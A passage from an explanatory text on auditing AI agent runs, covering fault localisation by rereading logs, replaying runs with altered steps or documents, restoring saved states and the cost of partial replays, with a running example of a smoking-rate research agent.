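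Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *VERSE*, calculate a limit on what rereading can achieve. VERSE is a system in which one model reads another agent's failed runs and repairs its harness. Suppose a failure has one of two possible causes, each with its own repair. Before anyone looks at the evidence, the causes have probabilities λ and 1 − λ. The overlap β measures how similar the evidence looks under the two causes:

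β = Σ √(P₁(x) · P₂(x))

Here P₁(x) and P₂(x) are the probabilities of finding evidence x under each cause, and the sum covers everything the evidence could be. If the evidence always reveals the cause, β is 0. If it is equally likely under both, β is 1. Wang and colleagues prove that someone who only re-analyses the same evidence will choose the wrong repair with a probability of at least

λ(1 − λ)β²

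For example, suppose a tool call failed either because it timed out or because the agent gave it the wrong arguments, and the two causes are equally likely. The log shows a vague error message after 80% of timeouts and 20% of calls with wrong arguments, and a specific message otherwise. Then β = √(0.8 × 0.2) + √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.8, and the limit is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.64 = 16%.

The best strategy here is to blame a timeout when the message is vague and the arguments when it is specific, which is wrong 20% of the time. (An intermediate step in the proof gives the stricter condition p(1 − p) ≥ 0.16 for the error rate p, and 20% meets it exactly.) Rereading the message does not lower this error rate. But suppose the auditor repeats the call with more time, and the repeated call succeeds after 95% of timeouts and 5% of calls with wrong arguments. An auditor who relied on that result would be wrong only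 5% of the time.

The theorem doesn't give the size of β in a real audit, and auditors rarely know it. If the log records "timed out after 30 seconds", β is close to 0 and reading the log is enough. But in the smoking run, nothing follows the second source's 15%. The agent may have judged the source unreliable, or it may have lost track of the figure. Both would leave the same gap after step 6, so rereading that step won't show which happened.

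### Faults planted in coding runs

Wang and colleagues tested how well a language model can find a fault by reading. They started with 297 coding runs that had solved their tasks and replayed them 3,868 times, each time damaging one step (a single message in the record) with one of 15 kinds of fault. Of these replays, 35.7% failed. The model then read 1,354 of the failures, along with the task and the failing tests, and named the step it considered faulty.

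| Planted fault | Failures | Exact step named | Exact step or a neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong arguments for a tool | 135 | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| Plausible but wrong fix | 252 | 73.8% | 76.2% |
| Deleted edit | 90 | 4.4% | 87.8% |
| Run ended too early | 169 | 0% | 100% |
| Repeated retry | 244 | 0% | 3.7% |
| All faults, including others | 1,354 | 36.9% | 57.3% |

The overall figure of 57.3% combines very different results for different kinds of fault. When the fault was an omission, the model usually pointed to the message just after the gap, which would be close enough for an auditor. It almost never located a repeated retry, because that fault is spread over a loop of similar messages. Without those cases, the figure would be about 69%.

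The model was better at identifying the kind of fault than at locating it. Its list of possible kinds included the right one 98.7% of the time, but the list averaged about three entries. Its first choice was right 62.0% of the time.

Faults that arise naturally seem harder to locate. In 208 failed runs that people had annotated, the model's first choice was a step they had marked only 22.6% of the time, compared with 9.7% for a random choice. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) cites an accuracy of about 14% for the best models on another benchmark.

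Replay gave firmer answers. Wang and colleagues took 298 runs that had failed without a planted fault, changed one step that the model had identified as the cause, and let the agent continue from there. They counted a repair only if it worked twice, and a single change repaired 50.3% of the runs. Allowing up to five changes raised the share to 67.1%.

They also looked for the fewest steps that would reproduce a failure. The median failed run had 129 steps, and 8 of them were enough to make the same tests fail. An auditor then has far less to read and knows that those steps can produce the failure by themselves.

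### Removing one document

The most useful small change to a research agent's run is often a change to a single document. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) removed one document at a time from what an agent had read and continued the run from that point. They did this for 23,322 documents across 1,000 HotpotQA questions and measured whether each removal led to a worse answer, a worse next query or more search rounds.

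They also gave each document and its question to a model with no other context, to see whether the document improved the answer. This measure barely correlated with the effect of removing the document (−0.026). Of all the documents, 35.7% looked useless when read alone but helped the agent in the run.

One question was about the political party of the sixth governor of Hawaii. An early document gave the governor's name, Linda Lingle, but not her party. The agent needed the name for its next query, which found the party. An auditor who looked only for passages that support the final answer would have skipped that early document.

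The exact share is uncertain. The agent used a small model with seven billion parameters, and some changes after a removal may have been due to chance, even at temperature 0. The share fell to 27.2% with a different measure of how useful a document looks by itself.

### Restarting from the same point

A restart is informative only if the agent actually resumes where the original run was. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with 24 saved states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random. They restored each state five times. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

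The saved states left out the position of the random number generator. Once the researchers saved that too, every restart matched the original. None of the differences had changed the final grade, so comparing only outcomes would have missed the problem. The test used a fixed program instead of a language model, so it doesn't show whether such differences would change a model's decisions.

An auditor should also restart the run without any change and compare it with the original. These unaltered restarts show how often the answer changes by chance. Suppose the smoking agent switches to D in 7 of 10 restarts with altered figures. That is strong evidence that the figures affect its answer if it never switches in the unaltered restarts, but weak evidence if it switches in 5 of 10 of them. Shah's system similarly changes one step, continues the run many times and compares the spread of outcomes.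 Shah has validated it only on artificial examples with known causes.

A research agent may be easier to restore than a coding agent, which changes files as it works. An agent that only reads web pages doesn't change them, so its message history is most of what has to be restored. Pakhomov and Nijkamp list four ways to alter a history: correct an error, insert one, replace the text with neutral text of the same length, or attribute the same text to a different source. An auditor could use the last method to present the 15% for B as the agent's own earlier note and see whether the agent then uses the figure.

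### Swapping B and D

In the smoking run, the natural test is to swap the figures for B and D. B would then fall 8 points, from 25% to 17%, and D would fall 9 points, from 22% to 13%, so an agent that follows the data should answer D.

The second source on B complicates this because B could still be the right answer whether or not the auditor moves that source's 15% figure for 2020 to D. If the figure stays with B, B's fall could be 10 points. If it moves to D along with the other figures, D's fall could shrink to 7 points. The auditor should therefore leave the second source out of both the swapped version and the unswapped version used for comparison.

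The auditor also has to continue the run from the first altered result, with the model writing every later step again. Editing the figures and asking only for a new final answer isn't enough, because the agent's notes after step 3 may repeat that B had 13%, which would contradict the new data. *CausalFlow* (2026), a method for finding which change to a failed run would have made it succeed, also re-executes everything after the step it replaces.

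If the agent answers D after the swap and B without it, its answer very probably depends on the figures. If it answers B both times, it may be relying on memory, and the auditor could replace the country names with codes to find out. The auditor couldn't tell from either result that the agent left out E, because the swap changes only evidence the agent looked for.

### What a partial replay costs

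Restarting a run from a late step takes less compute than a new run, but the saving is smaller than the share of steps skipped, because later steps take more compute than early ones. If the compute for each step grows in proportion to its position in the run, restarting from a fraction x of the way through a long run takes about 1 − x² of the compute for the full run. Restarting halfway takes 75%, and restarting with a tenth of the run left takes 19%.

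An attempt in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* costs $48.40 on average. At that rate, a restart that repeats only the last tenth of an attempt would cost about $9.20. Ten restarts with altered evidence and ten without would cost about $184, compared with $968 for twenty complete runs. Having a model read the record once costs far less, so it makes sense to do that first and use restarts only for the one or two pieces of evidence that decide the answer.

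For the smoking run, the options are:

| Test | What the auditor needs | What has to run again |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the question without search | The model | One answer |
| Change the 15% at step 6 | The model and the record of steps 1–6 | Step 7 |
| Swap the figures for B and D | The model, the record up to step 3 and altered pages | Steps 4–7 |
| Run everything on altered pages | The model, the search tool and altered pages | Steps 1–7 |

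The third test may also need pages that nobody stored, because the agent can send new queries after the swap.

Testing every document soon becomes expensive. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues needed about 23 restarts per question, which was practical with a small model and a limit of four searches. Zhang and Li had to build and check each altered dataset by hand, and cite compute and budget as the main reasons for their small sample. In coding, Wang and colleagues could repeat some recorded commands without calling a model, which saves most of the cost. This helps less with a research agent, because repeating its searches without the model doesn't test how the agent used the results.

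Restarting even one step requires the original model, a record of everything it had seen, and a way to put altered text into its history. A customer of a hosted research agent can often only send a new question. After the provider retires the model, nobody outside the company can run any of these tests. The auditor can still judge from the record how likely it is that the answer depended on the evidence, but should report this as an estimate and name the test that would have checked it.
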